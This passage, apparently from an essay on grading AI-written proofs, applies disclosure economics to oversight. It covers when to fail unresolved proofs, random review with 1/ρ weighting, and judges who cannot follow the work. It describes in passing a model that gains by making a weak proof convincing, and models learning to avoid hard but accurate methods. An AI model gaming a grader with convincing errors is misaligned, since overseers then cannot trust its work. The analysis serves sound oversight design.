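The case for harshness is strong where its assumptions hold, but all of them are doubtful in grading. An overseer can't penalize a report for skipping a section if they don't notice the omission. Disclosure takes space and skill, because the model has to write a proof that a particular reader can follow. And a model can write a clear, convincing proof that is wrong, whereas the salesman is assumed to be honest. If obscure work always fails and convincing errors sometimes pass, a model with a weak proof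 does best by making it convincing.

The most serious difficulty is that some honest sellers have no proof. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, notes that silence no longer implies the worst news if disclosure is costly or the manager may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are two sellers at each price, only one of whom can prove what the product is worth. Sellers who have proof will then stay silent if their products are worth $40 or less, and buyers should pay about $46 for a silent seller's product. A buyer who still assumed the worst would offer only $10, even to honest sellers whose products are worth more but who can't prove it.

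Counting unresolved proofs as failures also penalizes honest work on hard problems. A model trained under this rule would learn to avoid proof methods that are accurate but hard to follow, and perhaps the problems that need them.

People don't reliably reach the sceptical conclusion on their own either. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders disclosed good news but withheld worse news, although the theory predicts they would disclose all but the very worst. Receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. This matters mainly for human graders, because a training program can apply any rule without learning it.

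Random review supplies that feedback and shows how much scepticism is justified. If the judge reviews a random sample of 40 unresolved attempts and finds 12 right, the overseer can score every unresolved attempt 0.3 instead of failing them all or treating them as average. This avoids putting large weights on single attempts, but it is less fair to a brilliant but obscure proof, which also gets 0.3. The overseer also has to keep repeating the review, because the proportion of right attempts will change as the model learns.

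### When the draw is too small or the judge is stuck

Because each reviewed attempt is weighted by 1/ρ, reviewing a smaller fraction makes the estimate noisier. In the example with 400 unresolved attempts, reviewing one in ten gives an estimate of 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Reviewing one in a hundred raises the standard deviation to about 0.11, so the estimate could easily come out at 0.50 or 0.70. Averaging over more attempts helps with measurement, but each training update uses only a small group. At a review rate of one in a hundred, one reviewed attempt in that group would count for a hundred, and the model would learn a lot from whichever few attempts were randomly picked.

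Reviewing more cases can't help if the judge can't follow the work. Suppose the judge resolves only 30 of the 40 reviewed attempts and finds 9 of those 30 right. The other ten could all be right or all be wrong, so the model's accuracy is between 0.57 and 0.67, before allowing for chance. If the overseer discards those ten, he recreates the original incentive at the review stage.

The judge could be a panel of experts given a month, or a program that checks a fully formal version of the proof. Either would reduce the number of cases that nobody can resolve. The remaining cases may still be selected at random for review, but the review won't produce a grade. An overseer who knows in advance which problems lead to such proofs can exclude those problems before training, but the model then gets no practice on them.
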